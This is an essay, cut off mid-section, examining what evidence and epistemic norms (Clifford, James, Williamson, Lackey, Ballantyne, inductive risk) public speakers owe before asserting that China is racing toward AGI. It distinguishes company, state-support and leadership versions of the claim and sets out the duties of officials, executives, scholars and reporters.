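# What evidence is owed before saying that China is racing toward AGI

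## What the claim says, and where it came from

The claim that China is racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common premise in American debates about AI policy. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive tasks. Officials cite the claim when they ask for money or export controls, companies cite it when they argue about regulation, and journalists put it in headlines. People often assert it without giving a probability or naming any evidence. Its meaning has also shifted since 2017, so two people who assert it may disagree about who is racing and toward what.

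The claim matters because much of the case for an American race depends on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct that case from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; a country that controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate everyone else); national security depends on who gains that advantage; and some other actor is already racing or probably will. They argue that without the last assumption, there is no urgent need to race.

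*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the reasoning behind the belief that coming first would be decisive. On this view, AI systems take over AI research, so even a small lead compounds. The leader then develops weapons and defences faster than anyone can answer them, and can eventually disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. People who accept this argument have reason to fear a lead of a few months. Others can care about the race for milder reasons. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as AGI develops.

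Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also put the racers' view into numbers. Two powers each score 3 if neither races and 2 if both do; if only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. With those payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so learning the rival's plans would not change the decision. They reject this view because haste raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. If they are right, and racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, then the best choice can depend on whether the rival is racing, and a mistaken belief that it is could start a race that neither side wanted.

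The US government has already built policy on the idea of a race. The White House titled its July 2025 plan "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan", as the House Science Committee (2026) noted in its charter for a hearing on the plan.

### From the 2017 plan to the headlines of 2026

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017. That year China's State Council issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that likened the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, cited China's ambitions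 in 2019 when he urged technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, called for more research money and tighter export controls.

These early statements are about commercial products, military uses and general standing in AI, and they hardly mention AGI. Transformer dates the change to the Biden years, especially after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when senior officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. The article defends the thesis that the story serves the companies that tell it, but its author discloses that Transformer's main funder also paid for work at two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's thinking.

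Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the AGI version of the claim in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is more conditional than its reputation suggests. Aschenbrenner described what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), and he judged that American companies had so far bet far more on AI than any Chinese effort had. He forecast an all-out Chinese AGI effort and concluded that the United States should "operate under the assumption" that it was coming. A planner can reasonably prepare for something that has only a modest chance of happening, so this advice may be sound even if China is not racing now.

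In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made racing to AGI its first recommendation. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, asked Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also asked for long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top defence-priority rating for the things those companies need. The recommendation is for the United States to race, and it presupposes a Chinese competitor without describing one. The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack on AI and geopolitics, objected the same day that the evidence was "threadbare". A few months later Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) introduced an interview with two commissioners by citing a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China".

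The best-known wording comes from OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in which Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". The sentence describes America as approaching AGI and the Party as determined to overtake America, though a quick reader will take it to mean that the Party is determined to reach AGI by 2030. Two pages later, Lehane describes the Party as "determined to become the global leader by 2030". The date matches the target of the 2017 plan, which concerned leadership in AI. OpenAI (2025) repeated the point in a further submission that October, describing a Chinese "goal to overtake the US and lead the world on AI by 2030", and connected it to electricity, noting that China had added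 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51.

By 2026, writers were applying the claim to newer goals. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, a South China Morning Post report, applied it to AI that improves itself. The headline describes "China" as racing, while the line beneath it describes "Chinese developers" as trying to close a gap. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that the lead over "CCP-associated projects" limits how far American companies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him and replies that many stories of Chinese advantage confuse ambitions with achievements, resources with usable capabilities, and single examples with the whole country.

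### How the definition changes the claim

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any person across cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on where AGI ends and ASI begins. Amadori and colleagues define AGI as AI that can automate most tasks that people perform, and ASI as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain. The USCC defines AGI as systems as good as people or better, but adds that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". By Amadori and colleagues' definitions, the commissioners were recommending a race to ASI.

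Company heads can define AGI much less strictly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calling AGI his company's ultimate goal and describing it as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. His remark is direct evidence that a large Chinese company is pursuing AGI by his definition, but it leaves open whether Alibaba is pursuing the more capable kind of AGI that the Commission fears.

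Official Chinese usage is looser still, since 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), an analyst on the Commission's staff, distinguishes the two. She uses "general AI" for the Chinese concept, which she explains as AI with broad abilities that serves development goals such as higher factory productivity and is not measured against human cognition. On that reading, a Chinese document that promotes "general AI" may give no support to the claim that Beijing wants a machine that can outthink people.

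American terminology has also become imprecise. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. He was referring to technology that already exists. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to clarify that Meta's AI chief was not using the word in Trump's sense when he warned about superintelligence. If superintelligence means today's AI, then China is pursuing it, and so is every other country developing a language model.

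A speaker can therefore collect evidence using an easy definition of AGI and draw conclusions that depend on a demanding one. The dominance doctrine concerns ASI, or something close to it. In late 2026, jacquesthibs gave his impression in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Chinese AI companies were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they had begun to take AGI seriously as a prospect, but not what might lie beyond it. If this one observer is right, the race claim could be true of those companies if the goal is AGI but false if it is ASI.

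### Four questions in one sentence

Anyone who says that China is racing toward AGI takes a position on who "China" is, what the goal is, how urgent the effort is, how high a priority it has, and whether its purpose is to beat a rival.

"China" can mean the Party leadership, ministries, local governments, companies or researchers. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate on the race claim between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", and concluded that the question "assumes a monolith where none exists". Some Chinese start-up founders described AGI as their purpose, but Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said the best current systems were far from it. Policymakers mostly wanted practical applications.

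Even within the state, authority has several levels. The Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people under Xi Jinping, sets priorities in broad phrases. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into national policy such as the 2017 plan or the AI+ opinions of August 2025, which call for the spread of AI through industry, science, government and daily life. Ministries then write rules and funding calls, and provinces and cities add their own programmes. ChinaTalk traces one phrase through these levels. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology later made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that planned data centres with only 1,024 GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced initiatives, which focused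 on healthcare, government services and urban management.

A document from one level of government is weak evidence about the aims of another. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, but a poor province may want data centres for the investment they bring. According to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), Xi has restructured the Party's decision-making to increase his power over the policy agenda. A personal instruction from him to pursue AGI would therefore be far stronger evidence than any number of local subsidies.

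A government might pursue a goal other than AGI, such as general leadership in AI, which is what Lehane's wording describes, or the use of AI in every factory and hospital. Luong finds that American laboratories bet on ever larger frontier models, while China has organised around open models and rapid deployment, seeking leadership through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as racing along other dimensions of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. On this account, China may be racing toward something other than AGI.

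Racing also implies urgency and priority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI only if its conduct in AI development is "primarily driven" by the aim of getting there faster than others. A government that funds AGI research as one item among many does not meet that definition. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites Baidu, which showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. This delay is limited evidence against a race, because licensing holds up public release, and a state could restrict what citizens may use while pressing developers to train stronger models as fast as they could.

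The same definition requires a rival. Wu's stated reason for wanting AGI was that wages make up half of world output, so a machine that did the work would create the world's largest industry. That commercial motive would exist even if the United States had no AI companies. A government may also support AI research to avoid depending on foreign technology, or to keep from falling too far behind, without planning to finish first. Spending figures alone are rarely enough to tell these motives apart.

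### Intention and capability

All four questions are about what an actor is trying to do, but much of the evidence speakers offer is about what the actor is able to do. Aschenbrenner, for example, argued in his chapter that China could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms from poorly secured American laboratories. If all of that is correct, China could compete for AGI once it decided to. Whether it has decided to is a separate question, which he answered with a prediction. OpenAI's electricity figures don't show intention either, because a country that adds 429 gigawatts in a year has many uses for them besides AI.

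China could also intend to race toward AGI but lack the means. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that Chinese companies have not built clusters of 100,000 GPUs because American export controls keep them from getting the chips. If so, the lack of such clusters is evidence of inability, and the companies' intentions remain unclear. The Skeptic answers that China added over a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them across small, underused sites, which looks more like a lack of conviction than a lack of hardware. Luong leaves open the broader question of whether China emphasizes deployment as a strategic preference or as an adaptation to scarce computing power.

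### Three versions of rising strength

The claim that China is racing toward AGI has at least three versions, and each commits the speaker to more than the one above it in the table.

| Version | Who acts | Goal | Urgency | A rival to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company version: some Chinese companies seek AGI | Company heads and their researchers | AGI, as each company defines it | Not required | Not required |
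| State-support version: the state supports work toward AGI | Central bodies, ministries or local governments | AGI, possibly among other aims | One priority among several is enough | Not required |
| Leadership version: the leadership directs an urgent effort to reach AGI first | The top of the Party | AGI specifically | Ahead of competing priorities | Required |

There is good evidence for the company version. Besides Wu, ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek ("Our destination is AGI") and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. The state-support version depends heavily on definitions, since ministries and cities have plainly funded something under the name 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk found little support for the leadership version. As of early 2025, it found no central AGI project, no concentration of national resources, and no clear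 evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, though it warned that this could change.

The company version of the claim doesn't establish the leadership version, because even many prominent founders can pursue AGI without the state behind them. In the United States in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were openly working toward AGI or something like it, and the Commission still thought it necessary to ask Congress to set up a national programme. Nobody could have inferred such a programme from the companies' ambitions. Founders also have their own reasons to talk about AGI, including money, recruitment and belief, and they would probably talk much the same way whether or not the Politburo had given an order.

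The Party can direct a private company in ways that Washington ordinarily cannot, so the ambitions of a Chinese founder could become state policy at short notice. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and counted an authoritarian state's power to marshal resources quickly among China's advantages. But having this power doesn't show that the leadership has used it to pursue AGI, urgently and in order to be first, as the leadership version asserts. ChinaTalk wrote that it would suggest such a change in policy if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while the tone of their public statements shifted.

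## What a public speaker owes before asserting it

Someone who says in public that China is racing toward AGI believes it, or claims to, and invites other people to rely on it. Philosophers judge these two acts separately, and their work on both bears on the race claim. The classic arguments about when a person has a right to believe something date from the nineteenth century, and the work on when a person may assert something is mostly from the last thirty years.

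### Clifford and James on the right to believe

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that the ship is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts. He reasons that the ship has survived many voyages and that Providence will look after the families on board. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because his evidence gave him no right to that belief. If the ship had arrived safely, he would have been just as guilty, only "not found out". Clifford's general rule was that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". By this rule, a person who guesses today that the Politburo has ordered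 a race to AGI gets no credit if archives later show that the guess was right.

Clifford's other story is closer to the race claim. On an island, some people suspect the followers of a minority religion of stealing children. They form a society, publish accusations against prominent citizens and try to ruin their careers. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the accusers could easily have found the evidence of this if they had looked. Although the accusers were sincere, their neighbours no longer trust their judgment or regard them as honourable. The race claim is also a public statement about what other people are doing, and some of the evidence is easy to get. The main difference is that no commission can question the Politburo, so a careless speaker is less likely to be found out.

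Clifford accepted that people who are sure of something can still investigate before they act, as the shipowner could by having the ship inspected. But he thought their belief could still do harm, because someone who is already convinced can't investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. A speaker who has argued for years that China is racing, or that it isn't, therefore needs help from somebody who disagrees.

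Clifford's rule still allows people to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, and he called doing so a duty in many cases. Planning for a possible Chinese AGI programme can be one of those cases.

The American philosopher William James replied in *The Will to Believe* that Clifford had noticed the danger of believing something false but not the danger of missing many truths by never believing anything without proof. James compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. But James's own rule is narrower than his title suggests. He lets our hopes, fears and loyalties settle a question only when the choice is living, forced and momentous, and when it "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". A choice is living if both answers seem like real possibilities to the person choosing, forced if there is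 no way to avoid choosing, and momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse.

The choice between believing and rejecting the race claim isn't forced, in James's sense, though it is living for most people in the AI policy debate and may be momentous, at least for those who think a few months' lead would decide everything. Congress must either fund a national AGI programme or not, but a senator can vote for one while thinking there is only a 20% chance that China has its own. James would have resisted this separation of belief from action. He measured belief by willingness to act, and argued that a person who waits for proof of religion meanwhile lives more or less as if religion were false. That argument works best when there are only two ways to live. A government unsure about China has many options between a Manhattan Project and doing nothing,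 such as better intelligence, tighter security at laboratories, contingency plans and talks with Beijing.

The race claim also fails James's last condition, that the question be one that evidence cannot by its nature decide. Whether China's leaders have ordered an urgent effort to reach AGI first is a question of fact, and documents, budgets and witnesses can help to answer it. Some of the evidence is secret, which makes the question hard but not impossible in principle to answer. James recommended suspending judgment on most factual questions, and thought that even in human affairs the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none.

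James made an exception for beliefs that help make themselves true. A man who trusts that others like him is more likely to be liked, and train passengers could stop a few robbers if each believed the rest would stand up too. A mistaken belief that China is racing could also make itself true, by starting the race. But James defended such beliefs because they produced things people wanted, like friendship and safety. Anyone who fears a race has no such reason to believe in one before there is enough evidence. The train example might support offering mutual restraint before there is proof that China would accept it. However, a passenger who stands up alone gets shot, and supporters of racing fear something similar for a country that slows down alone.

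### What a flat assertion requires

A person may privately suspect many things that she may not simply state. The best-known account of the difference is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, under which one must assert something only if one knows it. Williamson compared this norm to the rules of a game: it would make assertion what it is, just as the rules of chess make chess what it is. In the abstract of *Knowing and asserting*, he granted that it is "by no means obvious" that assertion has such rules, and proposed to assume that it does and see what that explains.

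The rule that speakers should assert only what they know explains a good deal about ordinary conversation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. When a speaker states a fact, listeners can fairly ask "How do you know?", even though she never claimed to know anything. If she answers "Well, probably", they take her to have retreated. Lotteries are another example. Keith DeRose pointed out in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) that before the draw, the holder of one ticket among 20 million can properly say that it is probably a loser, but not that it is a loser.

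A popular argument for the race claim has the same structure as the lottery example. Great powers pursue decisive weapons, AGI would be a decisive weapon, and so China must be pursuing AGI. Even if both premises are true, the argument is based on what great powers usually do and includes no information about what China's leadership has decided. It may make a Chinese race likely, but under Williamson's norm a speaker who relies on it can say at most that China is probably racing.

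Since nobody can know what is false, a speaker with excellent evidence who turns out to be wrong has broken Williamson's norm. His defenders say that she has an excuse. In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Jennifer Lackey argues that the speaker needs no excuse, because people often assert what they do not know without deserving criticism. Under Lackey's alternative, it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, but she need not believe it. In what Lackey calls selfless assertion, a speaker asserts a claim because she sees that the evidence for it is strong, even though she can't believe it herself for reasons unrelated to the evidence. An analyst who has spent a decade dismissing Chinese talk of AGI as marketing might be unable to give up that view, but could still properly report that the evidence now points the other way.

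Suppose an analyst obtains what looks like a Politburo order to reach AGI first, has specialists authenticate it, and announces that China is racing. The order later proves to be a forgery. Lackey would say that the analyst spoke properly, and Williamson would say that she spoke improperly but excusably. Specialists had authenticated her evidence before she spoke. People who claim that China is racing usually have no comparable evidence, so they can't justify the claim just by choosing Lackey's more lenient norm.

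The two norms give different results for only one of the three versions of the claim. Both allow the company version. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, cites a leaked transcript of a closed-door investor meeting in May 2026 that shows Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek devoted to building AGI. The transcript matches what he and other founders have said in public. A speaker who has read their statements can know that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, as long as she says whose definition she is using.

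The norms differ on the claim that the Chinese state supports AGI. Anyone who has read the announcements can know that ministries and cities have funded 通用人工智能, but it is harder to establish which of the term's two meanings they intended. Under the knowledge norm, a speaker may not say flatly that the state supports AGI in the demanding sense unless she knows what the officials meant. Lackey's norm allows her to say so once the rest of the text makes that reading reasonable, even if it later proves mistaken.

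Neither norm permits a speaker who has only the public evidence to flatly assert the leadership version. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most. But he also said that, unlike many Americans, they don't interpret each new development as a step toward AGI. Sheehan is one expert among several and may be wrong, but a speaker would need a good answer to him before reasonably believing that the leadership had ordered a race.

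Doubters face the same test. Thompson reports that several AI experts long insisted that neither China's government nor its laboratories were putting significant money and computing power into building machines smarter than human experts, and that this certainty is weakening. The company version is now hard to deny flatly, given what the founders say. A doubter can know that the leadership version is false only if she knows there is no secret programme, and few outsiders can know that. She can still say that she has looked for a central AGI project and found no sign of one, and if she looked hard enough, under Lackey's norm she might be entitled to deny it outright.

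Some philosophers deny that assertion has special norms. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, argues that asserting is an action, and that the ordinary norms on action explain why some assertions are wrong. A public speaker would still have nearly the same obligations under this view. Telling legislators what a rival power intends is an action whose consequences she can foresee, so she needs good grounds for it, as she would for any other risky act.

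### Inquiring, and showing the evidence

The easiest part of checking the race claim is to read the Chinese text or a sound translation before relying on an American summary. Clifford's islanders failed at the easiest part of their own inquiry. If a summary translates 通用人工智能 as "AGI", the translator has already decided what the phrase means, which is a question the speaker needed to ask. Someone who can't read Chinese can compare two translations, or ask a Chinese reader how the rest of the document uses the phrase.

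She also has to look for evidence against her view. If she is inclined to make the claim, she could start with Sheehan, or with Ryan Hass (2026) in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings podcast. Its published summary calls the race framework an oversimplification of both countries' goals, but also describes Chinese AI innovation as driven by state planning, which is some evidence for the state-support version. If she is inclined to deny the claim, she could start with Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe.

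Clifford wrote that a man who says he is too busy to study a question properly "should have no time to believe." Nearly everyone in Washington would fail that standard if each person had to do all the research alone. But Clifford also allowed people to believe what others tell them, if there are reasonable grounds to suppose that the informant knows the matter and is telling the truth. An American executive may be honest but have no way of knowing what the Politburo has decided, while a Party spokesman may know but have reasons to mislead. Informants may also share a source, and if ten speakers all rely on the same essay, a listener has only one source. James called this kind of belief "faith in some one else's faith" and thought that much of what we believe is like this.

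Thompson's method is a realistic model for non-specialists. He writes that he has never pretended to be a China expert. For his article, he spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts on China and AI, read the primary sources they sent him, and printed their answers under their names, including answers that disagreed with each other. A congressional office or an AI company could do the same, and the work would be trivial compared with the stakes of the decisions they want to influence.

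After inquiring, the speaker should show what she found. The audience of a speech or the readers of a policy submission usually can't ask how she knows, as a listener in conversation can, so she should answer in advance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mikkel Gerken defends a rival to Williamson's norm under which a speaker must be able to give reasons for what she asserts, with the context determining which reasons are adequate. For the race claim, a useful answer would identify which version she is asserting and what kind of evidence she has for it, whether an official text, a founder's remark, a spending figure or an inference from how great powers behave.

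Instead of "China is racing toward AGI," a speaker could say "DeepSeek's founder has told investors that he is devoted to building AGI, and I suspect that the government will eventually back him, but I have no evidence that it has decided to." This version separates the fact from the guess, so a listener who knows more about the government can correct the guess without disputing the fact. The speaker should mention serious contrary evidence for the same reason. The shipowner did wrong by stifling his own doubts, and a speaker who leaves out her doubts keeps the audience from weighing them.

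### Staying within one's competence

Thompson began his article because people he talks to about AI safety often argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too. Since China won't, they conclude, America can't. He has lost count of the "blazingly intelligent people" around the AI industry who have told him "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended American strategy with claims about China.

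Ballantyne (2019) explains what is wrong with this in *Epistemic Trespassing*. An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgment in another where he is not. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne counts someone as an expert only if she has enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He calls many important questions hybridized because answering them takes evidence or skills from more than one field.

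Judging whether China is racing toward AGI takes some understanding of what AGI would require, which AI researchers have, and of how the Party makes and announces decisions, which China specialists have. Neither group can safely rely on its own guesses about the other's field. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden explosion driven by software. An American engineer who hears a Chinese scientist say "AGI" may therefore misunderstand what kind of project the scientist means.

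Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and an AI insider could offer a version of each. The insider might say that China specialists have nothing relevant to contribute, because the Party is too secretive for anyone to read. He might be right, but he would need to know the field to judge that. He might say that his own evidence is conclusive, since any government that understood AGI would race for it. That assumes that China's leaders understand AGI as he does, which is part of the dispute. Or he might say that his general skill in reasoning carries over.

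Ballantyne answers the appeal to general skill with research suggesting that skills transfer poorly between dissimilar fields. In one study, the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave professional historians and high school students fragmentary, conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. The historians asked who had written each document and why, while the students interpreted the texts in light of their own experience. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. Even a brilliant AI researcher reading a State Council opinion for the first time is probably more like the students than the historians, because he lacks the background to notice which phrases are routine and which are new.

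Trespassers often don't realise that they lack the relevant expertise, but Thompson's insiders begin by admitting it. On Ballantyne's account, this admission gives them a reason to lower their confidence. If they still argue as confidently as before, the disclaimer only makes them sound modest.

They would do better to learn the other field, or to keep to questions in their own, such as how far Chinese models trail American ones. Ballantyne also allows experts to make claims that are conditional on what another field establishes. An AI researcher can argue that if Beijing is determined to reach AGI first, an American pause would be dangerous, but he can't then recommend against a pause as though he had established that Beijing is determined. Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question from holding confident opinions about it, so outsiders are free to investigate. Since most important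 questions cross the boundaries between fields, Ballantyne suggests that we should "never trespass alone". An AI researcher whose account of Chinese policy has survived a specialist's criticism is in a better position than one who worked it out by himself.

The same applies to China specialists who make claims about AI. Sheehan handled this well when Thompson asked him about superintelligence. He doubted that it would give China a decisive strategic advantage, and said that people who work on nuclear security have difficulty with the idea.

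In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne on the economics blog Noahpinion, the writer asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The worry is fair, because a profession could protect its mistakes by accusing outside critics of trespassing. But Ballantyne defines expertise by evidence and skill, so a self-taught reader of Party documents with a good record could qualify, and a professor of Chinese literature might not. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think relevant skills and evidence excuse trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser also has a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. Deferring here means taking the experts' opinions, and the structure of their debates, very seriously. An insider who met this condition would know and say that specialists disagree about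 how serious China is about AGI.

### How the duties differ by role

Sanford Goldberg has proposed a norm of assertion that changes with context. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the standing a speaker needs depends partly on what everyone involved can reasonably assume about the audience's needs and the quality of the available information. Knowledge may be the default, but some settings require less and others perhaps more. If Goldberg is right, the same sentence about China can be acceptable from one person and irresponsible from another.

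An official with classified access may be the only kind of speaker who could know that the leadership version is true. But because the audience knows that she sees secret reports, it will assume that they support whatever she says about China. If her view comes from newspapers and think-tank papers, she should say so, or the audience will believe her because of reports that don't support her. If it comes from intelligence, she can usually say so without revealing sources, and can say how confident the agencies are. Sheehan told Thompson that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had said that if America loses AI to China, "it's all over". A listener can't tell from a remark like that whether Bessent was reporting an intelligence judgment or giving his own opinion.

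The head of an AI company knows a lot about models and chips but usually has no special knowledge of the Politburo. He also has something to gain, since fear of China can bring his company contracts, cheap power and lighter regulation. This doesn't make him wrong, but it puts him in a similar position to the shipowner, who found it easy to believe what saved him money. He should disclose this interest, have someone competent check what he says about China, and claim only what his own knowledge supports. He should also avoid wording that, like OpenAI's sentence about the Party and 2030, suggests more than he can defend.

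A scholar of Chinese politics or technology owes the most thorough inquiry, because other speakers will rely on her work when they don't have time to do their own. She should read the original sources, explain how she chose them, and tell readers how widely her colleagues share her view. When Chorzempa called himself "an outlier" for taking Chinese firms' AGI ambitions so seriously, he let any staffer who quotes him know that his is a minority opinion.

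Reporters owe readers more than an accurate quotation. "The senator said that China is racing toward AGI" is true if the senator said it, but the reporter chooses whom to quote and where to put the quotation, and readers may remember the claim and forget who made it. If an editor drops the attribution and prints the claim as a headline, an accurate quotation doesn't make the headline true. Reporters, unlike readers, can ask the senator how he knows. If he has no good answer, that belongs in the story, along with any obvious interest he has and the view of a specialist who disagrees.

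Forum writers owe less evidence, mainly because their readers expect speculation. The writer who suggested that Chinese companies were "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" offered it as an impression. Clifford would have held even obscure writers to the full standard, since he thought a villager in an alehouse could help to keep a superstition alive. That seems too strict for someone who is thinking aloud and says so. But self-published writing can spread widely, as Aschenbrenner's essays did, and a writer who hopes to influence policy should meet the standard of the audience he hopes to reach.

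### Opinion, debate and warnings

Opinion columnists may find all this too strict. Readers expect them to take a side, and debate works partly because people push their positions further than a neutral judge would. James had some sympathy with this. He thought the best investigator is eager for one side to be right and equally nervous of being deceived, and that a person with no interest in the result is useless. Many philosophers who reject Williamson's norm also find it implausible that someone does wrong by asserting what she has adequate evidence for but doesn't know.

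Looser rules make sense where everyone knows they apply. In a philosophy seminar, a speaker can defend a thesis she half believes, and nobody will act on it. Readers of a newspaper column about China, however, can't tell which sentences the writer would defend under questioning. The opinion in such a column is mostly about what America should do. Whether the Politburo has ordered a race is a factual premise, even in an opinion column. The columnist can take as strong a position as she likes on policy while being honest about how uncertain that premise is.

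The more serious worry is that a rule against speaking without knowledge could suppress warnings. If China did begin a secret programme, the early evidence would be fragmentary, and people who followed the rule could stay quiet until it was too late. Jonathan Kvanvig observes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides in the philosophical debate accept that such norms can be overridden, for instance when someone's life is at stake. Those who fear a Chinese victory in AI think a great many lives are at stake.

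A strict rule about flat assertions still allows warnings, because a hedged statement needs less evidence. A lottery player who isn't entitled to say that her ticket will lose can say that it probably will. An analyst with only fragmentary evidence can immediately say that there are signs of a new Chinese programme, describe them, and urge the government to prepare. But even a hedged statement needs some evidence. "China may be racing toward AGI" is nearly empty if it means only that nobody has ruled it out, and a speaker who uses it to frighten people without having any particular signs in mind is hedging only in her wording.

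A campaigner who says that only a flat statement will move Congress, because nobody listens to "may", is probably right sometimes. But a flat statement moves people more because they assume the speaker knows it is true, and if she doesn't know, she is misleading them to get their attention. Kvanvig's exception allows that this could be justified in a real emergency, such as when someone shouts that a building is on fire and has no time to explain. Arguments about a Chinese AGI programme have gone on for years, so speakers have had plenty of time to add a sentence about the evidence.

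## How the cost of being wrong changes the standard

Williamson's norm sets the same standard for a remark about the weather and for testimony about a rival power's plans. Other philosophers think that the evidence a person needs depends partly on what would happen if she were wrong. They use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, on incomplete evidence. The inductive risk is high for the race claim because either mistake could be disastrous, and people in the AI debate disagree about which would be worse.

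### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher of science Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but she can accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that ethical judgments about the seriousness of mistakes are part of the scientist's job.

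In *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as a tumour makes dioxins look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while one who counts none may leave people exposed. Douglas argued that scientists should consider such consequences even when they choose methods and describe their data.

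Someone who counts official Chinese documents about AGI has to decide whether each ambiguous use of 通用人工智能 means AGI or general-purpose AI. If she counts them all as AGI, she will conclude much more readily that China has a national AGI programme than if she counts them all as general-purpose AI, and readers who see only the total won't know that her conclusion depends on that choice. She can prevent this by reporting both counts.

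However, fear of a Chinese AGI programme can't settle what an ambiguous document means. Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values can influence how much evidence is enough but can't replace evidence. A speaker who thinks a missed warning would be catastrophic may act on weaker evidence than her colleagues would, but her fear doesn't give her more evidence.

### Reporting a probability instead

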